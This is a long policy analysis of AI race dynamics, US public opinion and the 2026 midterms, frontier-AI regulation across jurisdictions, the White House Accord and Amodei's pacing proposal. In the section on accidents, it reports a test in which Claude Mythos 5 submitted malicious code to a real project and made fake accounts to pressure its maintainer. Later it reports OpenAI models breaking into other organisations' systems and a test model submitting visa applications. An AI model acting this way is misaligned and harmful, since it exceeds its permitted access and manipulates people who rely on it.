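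Anthropic has argued since *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that powerful AI is probably coming whatever any one company does, so it is better to have careful developers at the frontier than to leave it to careless ones. In its view, careful developers there can study the most advanced models, show that safety measures are practical and have a say when governments write rules. OpenAI similarly argues in its charter that it has to be at the cutting edge to influence how AI affects society.

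The race models give this argument little support on speed. In the 2013 model, a third company raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67% when no company knows its own capability or its rivals'. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing companies and 57% with three, even if the third almost stops its capability research. On those figures, a company that contributed only restraint would have done better never to enter. The comparison is rough, because Gan spreads the same total danger over however many companies there are. It also assumes that no other newcomer would have taken that company's place, which Anthropic disputes.

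The argument is stronger where a careful company's work spreads to its rivals. If Anthropic finds a safety method that everyone adopts, the safety threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model rises faster and pacing becomes easier to sustain for the whole industry. The argument is also stronger where a company persuades governments to impose a common rule, which in Gan's model is worth almost four times as much as one company's restraint. Anthropic has published a lot of safety research and has led its main American rivals to endorse pacing in principle. But it has also spent billions of dollars on capability research and sold increasingly strong models, which gives those rivals a reason to hurry.

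Evidence about the past is unlikely to settle the dispute, because nobody can observe how fast the other companies would have moved without Anthropic. A better test will come if a binding limit has a realistic chance of being adopted. If Anthropic supports the limit even when that means losing its own lead, the case for having a careful company at the frontier will look much stronger than it does now.

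## How public concern becomes political pressure

Politicians are more likely to impose binding limits on AI companies if they expect to win votes by doing so or lose votes by refusing. Most Americans worry about AI and want the government to regulate it, but very few rank it among their top issues. Headlines about polls often fail to distinguish between worrying about AI, supporting regulation and voting based on the issue, which makes the political pressure look greater than it is.

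### Worry, support and votes

The belief that AI is moving too fast is widespread and fairly stable. In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults, 64% said AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). The share who said too quickly was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. Pew Research Center found a similar overall share, 63%, in February (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16% did, so the majority probably doesn't come from pushing undecided people into an opinion.

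General attitudes are negative too, though how negative depends on the question's wording. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys, each of about 1,300 to 3,500 randomly recruited adults, and all five found more negative views than positive ones. When Pew offered "equally concerned and excited" as an answer, 37% chose it, 52% were more concerned and 9% were more excited. When Quinnipiac University asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, 55% said more harm and 34% said more good.

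Wording matters much more for questions about extinction. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September, Quinnipiac University asked adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. But a person can be somewhat concerned about something that "could potentially" happen and still think it very unlikely. Far fewer people agreed that extinction was likely in a survey of 3,008 registered voters reported in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). The table adds figures from Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and from YouGov, which asked about technology in general.

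| Opinion | Share of respondents | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University |
| Fear that AI could end humanity | 63% | Common Dreams |
| Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% | YouGov |
| Think it likely that AI will make humanity extinct | 27% | Jain |
| Name AI as one of their two top issues | 6% | Jain |

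Support for regulation is broad. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed this. The question is a weaker test of support than it looks, because most people already want AI to slow down and would not see the delay as a drawback. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) made 1,007 likely voters choose between policies, and mandatory safety standards beat every alternative. The institute is an advocacy group and chose the alternatives, so its result deserves less weight than Quinnipiac's.

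The public seems less worried than the White House about losing to China, the usual argument against slowing AI development. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half thought the same about competing with China.

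People are much less sure who should regulate AI. In Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63% of registered voters doubted that the federal government could regulate AI properly. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. Voters who trust neither party on AI have little reason to switch parties over the issue.

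The 6% in the last row of the table should most discourage anyone who hopes that fear of AI will decide elections. People who expect extinction but rank other issues higher can still take the danger seriously, so Jain's headline is unfair to say they "don't care". But a politician gains little by pleasing them on AI if they vote on another issue, such as rent.

### Attitudes outside the United States

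Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI. They are the most likely of all the nationalities surveyed to expect it to damage their country's economy, according to Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026). On average across the 32 countries in Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), people are about as excited by AI as they are nervous, and often both. People in Asia and Latin America are more excited, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. The averages are 51% excited and 50% nervous, compared with 29% and 62% in Britain, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*.

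Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Using AI does not seem to end people's worries about it. People in rich countries with many daily users tend to be more afraid of what AI will bring, a pattern Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

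Pressure for restraint is therefore strong in the United States, where most of the leading developers are. An international limit would also need support from governments whose voters are more enthusiastic about AI and so give them less reason to sign. But those governments may have more freedom to act. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), people in Southeast Asia are the most optimistic about AI and the most willing to trust their governments to regulate it.

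### Petitions and protests

An opinion held by millions of people has little effect until someone organises them. A campaign group can tell its members how a politician voted, find an opponent to support and campaign again at the next election. A petition does much less, because anyone can sign it and a government can ignore it without penalty.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading company paused. In October 2025 the institute organised a stronger statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and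 the public strongly supported developing it. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The signatures showed that concern crossed the usual political lines, but no government with a leading developer adopted the ban.

Street protests have stayed small. In September 2025 a few people went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and neither company stopped its work.

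Protest by employees has had more effect, probably because they are hard to replace. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, cancelled a planned second donation of $25 million to the industry's main campaign group, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI. The $25 million is almost as much as industry-side groups went on to spend in the whole election.

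### Data centres on the ballot

Voters put direct pressure on the industry on 3 November 2026, when 41 local measures on data centres appeared on ballots in 10 states. According to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), the industry lost 40 of them, including almost 20 in Ohio, and won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Measures like these usually reach the ballot where opponents are already organised, so the results exaggerate how united the country is against data centres. But exit polls also found that large majorities of voters opposed data centres in their own communities (CBS News, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026).

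Most of this opposition has little to do with rogue AI. Quinnipiac's March poll of 1,397 adults found 65% against an AI data centre in their community, with 72% citing electricity costs and 64% water use (Texas Scorecard, 2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 citizens at about the same time and found 49% opposed, 21% in favour and 30% neutral. In a Politico poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, support for a local data centre fell from 37% to 23% if the monthly electricity bill would rise by $5, and to 12% if it would rise by $50.

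Jobs are the other everyday worry. Nearly eight in ten adults expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade, according to Gallup and Bentley University figures in Semafor. Annenberg found that 41% of employed people were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. People seem to care more when the threat is close. Jain reports that voters oppose a ban on automation in most industries but support one in software engineering and manufacturing, the two industries where workers already encounter AI most.

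Parents worry about what chatbots do to their children, and several families have sued AI companies after teenagers' suicides. In YouGov's survey, 79% of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on children's development, almost twice the share who worried that it would end the human race.

### When these coalitions help safety policy

An alliance between AI safety groups and people who want cheaper electricity or safer chatbots helps safety policy when both sides need the same rule. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Campaigners for children, musicians, state officials and AI safety groups had all opposed the ban because they wanted states to stay free to regulate AI. Safety groups probably could not have won 99 votes alone. Requiring companies to report serious accidents, or to pay for the damage they cause, could attract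 a similar alliance.

The alliance is less useful when a politician can satisfy the larger group without affecting frontier AI. A company that builds its own power station and pays for a town's new school may end local opposition and still train the model it had planned. Age checks may protect children from a chatbot but do nothing about the next model's ability to break into computer systems.

Limits on data centres restrict compute but may also push it elsewhere. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs warned investors after the election that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. A restriction on that scale could slow frontier AI development. But companies can move data centres to other states, to other countries "or even into space", as the technology writer Casey Newton points out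 in Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). American regulators would find it harder to inspect data centres abroad, such as in the Gulf, than those at home.

A company that runs short of compute also decides for itself what to cut, and it might not cut capability research. Investors do not seem to expect much restraint. Revell (2026) writes in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that analysts still expect robust AI spending in 2027.

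### What the campaign money bought

Campaign groups on both sides of the AI regulation debate spent heavily in the midterms, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited money as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Gage counts $72.3 million from super PACs focused on AI, with $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups that want stricter rules. Curi's figure for the safety side is $48 million by mid-October, which also includes money from individual donors.

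| Groups | Main sources of money | Approach | Results in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future and its affiliates | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and Greg and Anna Brockman | Support candidates in both parties who favour light regulation | Lost three competitive races; won in safe seats and one contested Florida district |
| Public First and its affiliates | Anthropic, which gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit, and some of its staff | Support candidates in both parties who favour binding rules | Four Democrats won; four of five Republicans lost |
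| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Oppose candidates they consider too close to the industry | All their targets lost |

This kind of political spending works largely by making candidates afraid. In 2024 the cryptocurrency industry spent so much on elections that many candidates became reluctant to criticise it. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor, told Axios that he gave to candidates in both parties because he did not want AI companies to repeat this. If members of Congress now believe that Leading the Future cannot defeat them, its money has lost much of its influence, whether or not the issue of AI changed many votes.

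That could change quickly, because Leading the Future has more than $20 million left and says it is preparing for 2028, and its backers could afford far more. The safety side also depends heavily on Anthropic, an AI developer. Anthropic could easily give much more, since its $40 million equals about five hours of its third-quarter revenue, but it could also stop giving if it came to dislike the rules its candidates proposed.

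### Did AI decide any races?

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the result at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Newton calls anger at the administration's closeness to the AI industry a powerful factor, alongside prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centres. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted, whom he called "the face of data centers". Gage cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote.

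Hashim thinks AI did not decide people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. NBC's exit polls found that voters were most concerned about the economy (Knox, 2026, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*). The two NBC results can both be right, because a voter can call AI a major factor when asked about it and still put the economy first when asked to choose. High electricity bills, for example, would count as both an AI concern and an economic one.

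The campaign groups' results favour Hashim's reading, because party explains them much better than the issue of AI does. Public First backed candidates in both parties who took similar positions on AI, and its Democrats won while most of its Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat the Republican backed by Public First.

The perfect record of the groups that opposed candidates is also less impressive than it looks. Gage counts eleven defeats, but both groups targeted Husted, so there were ten candidates. Nine of them were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. The exception is Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat in Los Angeles. A Democratic wave cannot explain his defeat, but one race is not enough to show that AI money made the difference. A better test would compare the swing in targeted districts with that in similar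 districts the groups did not target.

I think AI probably lost a few candidates some votes in places with an unpopular data centre, but made little difference to who controls Congress. Politicians may still act as if it mattered more. Several Democrats mentioned AI in their victory speeches, and Hashim expects Democrats to pass a strong law on frontier models in early 2027. For that to happen, Trump would have to sign it, or two-thirds of both houses would have to override his veto.

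Either route needs Republican support, and worry about AI is becoming more partisan. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI might end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. If AI safety becomes a Democratic cause, Democrats will push harder for it, but it may lose the Republican votes it needs.

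### What accidents change

Accidents can make a neglected issue urgent within days. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that policy changes when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political mood come together. He called this a policy window, and it usually closes soon. An accident gets the problem recognised and often creates the favourable mood, but if nobody has a proposal ready, politicians may pass whatever is available or nothing.

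Polls can't easily predict how strongly the public will react to AI. Jain compares AI to abortion, where surveys before 2022 did not show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, would hurt Republicans. Opinion shifted once the ruling was overturned. Two incidents in 2026 show that the strength of the reaction depends heavily on whether people can see the victims.

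In January, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, after users had made it produce sexualised images of real women and children. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into Musk's social network X, and X restricted the image tool, all within a few weeks. The victims were easy to identify, the cause was obvious and the company could fix much of the problem by switching off a feature. The response did not limit how powerful a model xAI could train next.

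The other incident happened in July, during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The model had internet access, and its safeguards against cyberattacks were off. The institute reported that no harm resulted. This incident is much closer to loss of control than the Grok images are, but the public had nothing to see and no victim to sympathize with.

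Such incidents and warnings seem to have influenced leaders and executives more than voters. The executives' call for pacing, the appeal by 22 leaders and ministers, and the agreement between Trump and Xi on a channel for AI incidents all came in September. The timing does not prove that the incidents caused any of them, and none of them stopped a company from training a model.

Public opinion on the basic questions hardly changed over the same period. The share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast rose by one point between February and September, in two slightly different polls, and the share who expected more harm than good fell by two points in Quinnipiac's polling. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes growing concern in mid-September, so the incidents may have made some worried people more worried without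 causing many others to worry.

Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with Jain, fears that only a crisis will make AI a top issue for voters. A crisis could still allow restraint in time if it were serious enough to frighten people, small enough to recover from, and well ahead of anything worse, but nobody can control the order in which accidents happen. Elections are also slow compared with the technology. The race between three companies in Gan's model ends in 18 months, while Americans elect a new Congress every 24 months.

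## How governments turn concern into rules

To restrain a frontier developer, a government needs information about what the company is building, technical staff who can judge it, legal authority to order changes, penalties large enough to deter the company, and the ability to act before harm occurs. If any of these is missing, the others may achieve little.

No government had all five in December 2026. The main differences in law are these:

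| Jurisdiction | What developers must report | Legal power to stop a model | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Risk assessments, test results, serious incidents | Yes, for models on the European market | 3% of worldwide yearly sales |
| China | Security assessment before public release | Yes, for services offered to the public | Set by several laws; regulators can also suspend the service |
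| United Kingdom | Nothing specific to frontier models | No | None |
| United States, federal | Nothing by statute | None written for AI | None |
| California | Safety plans, serious incidents | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | Safety plans, serious incidents | No | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. If training took more than 10^25 computing operations, the Act presumes that the model carries "systemic risk". The developer must test it, reduce any serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Companies can show they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic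 and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the Act, but has to show its compliance another way.

The Commission can demand documents, examine a model directly or through outside experts, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also impose large fines. For Anthropic, a fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter rate of sales.

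The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, and models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The well-known delays to the Act affect its rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone those rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

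The Act's biggest gap is that most of its duties apply only once a company places a model on the market. A developer that uses a model only internally, to speed up its own research, largely escapes them, although a loss of control could begin at that stage. The AI Office may also struggle to enforce the Act, because it has few testers and the companies whose work they judge can pay much more.

### China and the United Kingdom

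China has had binding rules for generative AI since August 2023, a year before the AI Act entered into force. A company must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion. The national standard for these assessments lists 31 risks, most of which concern content, such as political subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated material.

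China's 2023 rules exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public, so officials learn much more from them about what a chatbot says than about what an unreleased model can do. The government can make companies comply quickly, because a Chinese company would find it very hard to refuse an instruction from the state, but it has so far used this power mainly to control information. Chinese officials know about the danger of losing control of AI, since a voluntary framework from September 2025 discusses it, but they have not set a binding limit to address it.

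Britain is strong in testing AI models, an area where China's published rules are weak. Its AI Security Institute employs some of the best testers in any government and sees models before release, but only by agreement with developers. No statute lets it demand a model, delay a release or fine anyone. The government said in July 2024 that it would legislate for the most powerful models, but it has not passed such a law.

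Ofcom, the British regulator, could investigate X over sexualised images because the Online Safety Act lets it fine a platform up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. But no British body could order xAI to postpone training its next model. Testing by agreement has one advantage, since companies may be more open with an institute that can't punish them. A law could keep some of that openness by guaranteeing the institute access and giving the power to punish to a different body.

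### American states and the fight over federal law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and may not punish employees who warn about risks. New York's RAISE Act is similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours and creates a small oversight office.

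The California and New York laws are both weaker than their first versions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter Californian bill in 2024, and New York's legislature originally approved fines of $10 million and $30 million. Anthropic earned $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter, so the fines in the final laws will not deter it. Companies also write the plans they must follow, which gives them a reason to keep those plans vague. The laws are still useful because they make companies give the state information they could otherwise withhold.

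Whether state AI laws survive depends on the federal government. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, but Congress can override one, a power called preemption. A June draft bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July, Obernolte and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers. It would also set uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

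There is a good argument for one national rule, because a catastrophe would affect people outside California and fifty different state audits would waste scarce experts' time. But if Congress overrides state laws before agreeing on federal duties, the country will lose its only binding rules on frontier AI and may never replace them. A federal law that sets a minimum and lets states go further would avoid that, though with some duplication.

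Congress has passed no legislation on AI risk so far. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and the president opposed regulation. However, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

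Without a statute, federal testing depends on agreements. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) describes agreements that let CAISI, the American counterpart of the British institute, examine models before and after release. CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, who came from Anthropic, was reportedly pushed out after four days. In June, Trump's Executive Order 14409 told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026). The administration finished the scheme in August but did not publish it.

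### The White House Accord

The main federal response to this year's safety failures is a set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft and Amazon, which own much of the compute, did not sign.

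The Accord says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes what it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
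4. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The text says that laws might eventually make sense, but it creates no legal duty, penalty or limit on the speed of development, so Gan's prediction that it will not slow the race is unsurprising. Trump called the text "morally binding". Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

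The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting about compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that a company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract, because there is no deadline for the auditor to finish.

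The audits will probably catch some careless mistakes. Their weakness is that each company chooses its own auditor, and the audited companies write the standards together. Financial auditing had a similar problem until the energy company Enron collapsed. Congress then created a public board in 2002 to inspect the auditors, but the Accord has no such board.

Events at OpenAI show why the fourth layer may matter most. As Basu recounts, *The New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety warnings from inside the company. Months after those warnings, its models started breaking into other organisations' systems. People inside OpenAI evidently saw the problem, but the executives could ignore them. A board committee gives such warnings a second route, but its members also answer for the company's commercial success.

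The government may learn more through the task force, whose 120-day work programme runs from 15 October to mid-February. One of its leaders is building a system for companies to report breaches and other failures. Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force warned companies that it would not tolerate late notification, but it discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A company that publicly claimed to follow the Accord but did not might face a charge of deceiving its customers, but that would punish the false claim without restricting the model.

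### Amodei's proposal

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would go much further. Companies would have to disclose serious incidents and assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or testers they license would examine the models. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. After a defined administrative process, the government could block a release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.

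The proposal would also bar any model significantly more capable than existing ones from helping to improve its successors for 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend that period. The last principle is pacing, the subject of Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

These rules would improve on the AI Act most by covering models a company never sells. They would slow AI development moderately. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. The second delay is probably longer because more generations of models, each with its own wait, come before that milestone. The estimate is very uncertain,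 and it assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement, however small.

That last assumption is generous, because the text covers only "significantly greater" capabilities. A company could divide one large advance into several small ones and argue that none was significant. An agency would need its own measurements to reject that argument, and governments lack people who can measure capabilities well. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, published in June, has a similar weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint lists duties as if they were separate, when audits and risk evaluations rely on things that have to exist first.

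Cruder rules might need less judgment. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest four, starting with the simplest:

- A temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve customers.
- A minimum share of compute for customers, perhaps 70%, and another for safety research, perhaps 25%, with the company publishing nearly everything the safety share produces.
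- A ban on using any model for AI research until about nine months after its training ends.
- A maximum level of risk, which independent assessors would estimate.

The second rule would change the companies enormously. Anthropic spends at most 27% of its compute budget on serving paying customers, so it would have to multiply that share by more than two and a half. But the rule would be hard to evade, because auditors can count chips more easily than they can measure danger. The fourth rule is the group's ideal, but its example limit, an existential risk of less than 1% per month, would allow a risk of about 11% over a year. Few voters would accept that if they understood it, and no assessor can currently tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

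Amodei's plan has not attracted much support. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

### Is it regulatory capture?

Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. The usual charge is that large companies welcome costly rules because small rivals cannot afford them. If the tests and evaluators cost $50 million a year, Anthropic could cover them with about six and a half hours of revenue, while a start-up with sales of $100 million would have to spend half its revenue on them.

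But a start-up of that size could rarely afford to train a frontier model, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and lawmakers can exempt such start-ups, as SB 53 already does for its heaviest duties. The proposal also doesn't fit the charge well, because a company seeking protection would ask Congress to cancel state laws and limit lawsuits. Amodei wants states to remain free to go further in most areas, and he rejects the idea that obeying the law should shield a company from liability (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). The waiting period would mainly hold back whoever has the strongest model and give weaker rivals time to catch up.

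A stronger version of the charge is about profits. Frontier developers spend most of their compute on research because their competitors do. If a law made all of them slow down, they could keep selling their existing models and spend less on the next ones, much as a cartel benefits from lower output. Anthropic, which made an operating loss in the third quarter, might gain a lot from such a law. The limit can still be necessary even if developers profit from it, just as fishing quotas can be worthwhile even though they raise the price of fish. But the possible gain is a good reason for a public agency to write the standards, for newcomers to have a clear way to enter the market, and for competition authorities to watch prices.

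By that test, the administration's own arrangements look worse than Amodei's. Under the Accord that Sacks praised, six large companies meet to set standards for themselves, which does not remove the real risk of capture. The unpublished testing scheme also worries smaller developers, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Companies that release open models, which anyone can download, do not know whether they may submit these models for testing, and some fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

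### How slow is a law?

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 and gained the power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a little over 63 months later. By comparison, OpenAI moved six steps in its model numbering in 323 days, from releasing GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 to previewing GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026, an average of one step every 1.8 months.

63 months ÷ 1.8 months per release = 35 releases

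The result depends heavily on what counts as a new model. GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, 29 months before GPT-5, so if only whole generations count, the Act took only about two generations, which is still slow. The original proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them during the negotiations.

California was much faster. SB 53 took effect just under 12 months, or about seven releases, after it was introduced. But it followed the failed bill of 2024, and it requires far less than the AI Act. If Congress received a bill in January 2027 and moved as fast as California, the law would take effect in early 2028.

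Most of this delay happens once. After a law passes, the speed of the response depends on how quickly an agency can use it, and a general power to block dangerous models does not need rewriting for every release. Specific numbers in the law go out of date much faster. A threshold of 10^26 operations will miss dangerous models if developers learn to build them with less compute, so an agency needs the authority to change it.

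### Faster instruments

Governments can sometimes act without a new law. In March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority used existing privacy rules to make OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks. Existing liability law also encourages care without inspectors, but courts act after the harm and often take years. Liability also works badly for the largest disasters. Nobody would be left to sue after human extinction, and a company worth $2 trillion, roughly the valuation Anthropic hoped for when it prepared its share sale, could not pay for $10 trillion of damage.

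Governments can also refuse to buy from careless companies, which takes only a change in purchasing rules. But the money involved is small. A $200 million defence contract equals about one day of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Refusal would hurt more if every company that sells to the government also had to stop buying from careless companies, but governments could easily misuse a threat on that scale.

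Emergency powers are quicker and stronger. In October 2023, President Joe Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require developers to report large training runs and the results of safety tests. The requirement took effect without a vote in Congress, and Donald Trump revoked the order the same way when he returned to office in January 2025.

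The fastest American action so far came in June 2026. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, said that it did not authorise compulsory licensing of models. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, whose hacking abilities had alarmed officials, and the public lost access to both. The controls affected users in the United States too, probably because American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It had approval for a broad launch by 8 July.

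The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing by the president alone, under rules outsiders can't read. The think tank, a liberal opponent of the administration, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its main worry is favouritism. The Defense Department has been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and outsiders can't tell how much the controls are motivated by that dispute rather than by safety.

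The June episode shows that Washington can act within days to delay public access to a frontier model, but the delay did not stop either company from training its next model. The unpublished scheme might go slightly further, since companies would reportedly have to limit their own employees' use of a model during the 30-day review. That would be similar to Amodei's waiting period, but shorter and not backed by law.

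The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, provided that the government discloses its use of the power, courts can review that use and Congress can overturn it. Such a law could be short, and Congress could pass it before settling questions about audits, thresholds and preemption. The law would have to cover training and internal use to restrain development as well as release.

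## How nuclear weapons came under partial control

A government can enforce its laws only on developers it can punish, so a country that slows its own companies still has to worry about those abroad. Governments faced the same problem with nuclear weapons after 1945. Their first attempt at control failed completely. Later agreements limited nuclear testing, the spread of the bomb to new countries and eventually the number of bombs, but most came decades after the danger was clear.

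### The plan that failed in 1946

Scientists called for international control before anyone had used the bomb. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the American project and start negotiating. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes", as Zaidi and Dafoe recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), a study of the years 1944 to 1951.

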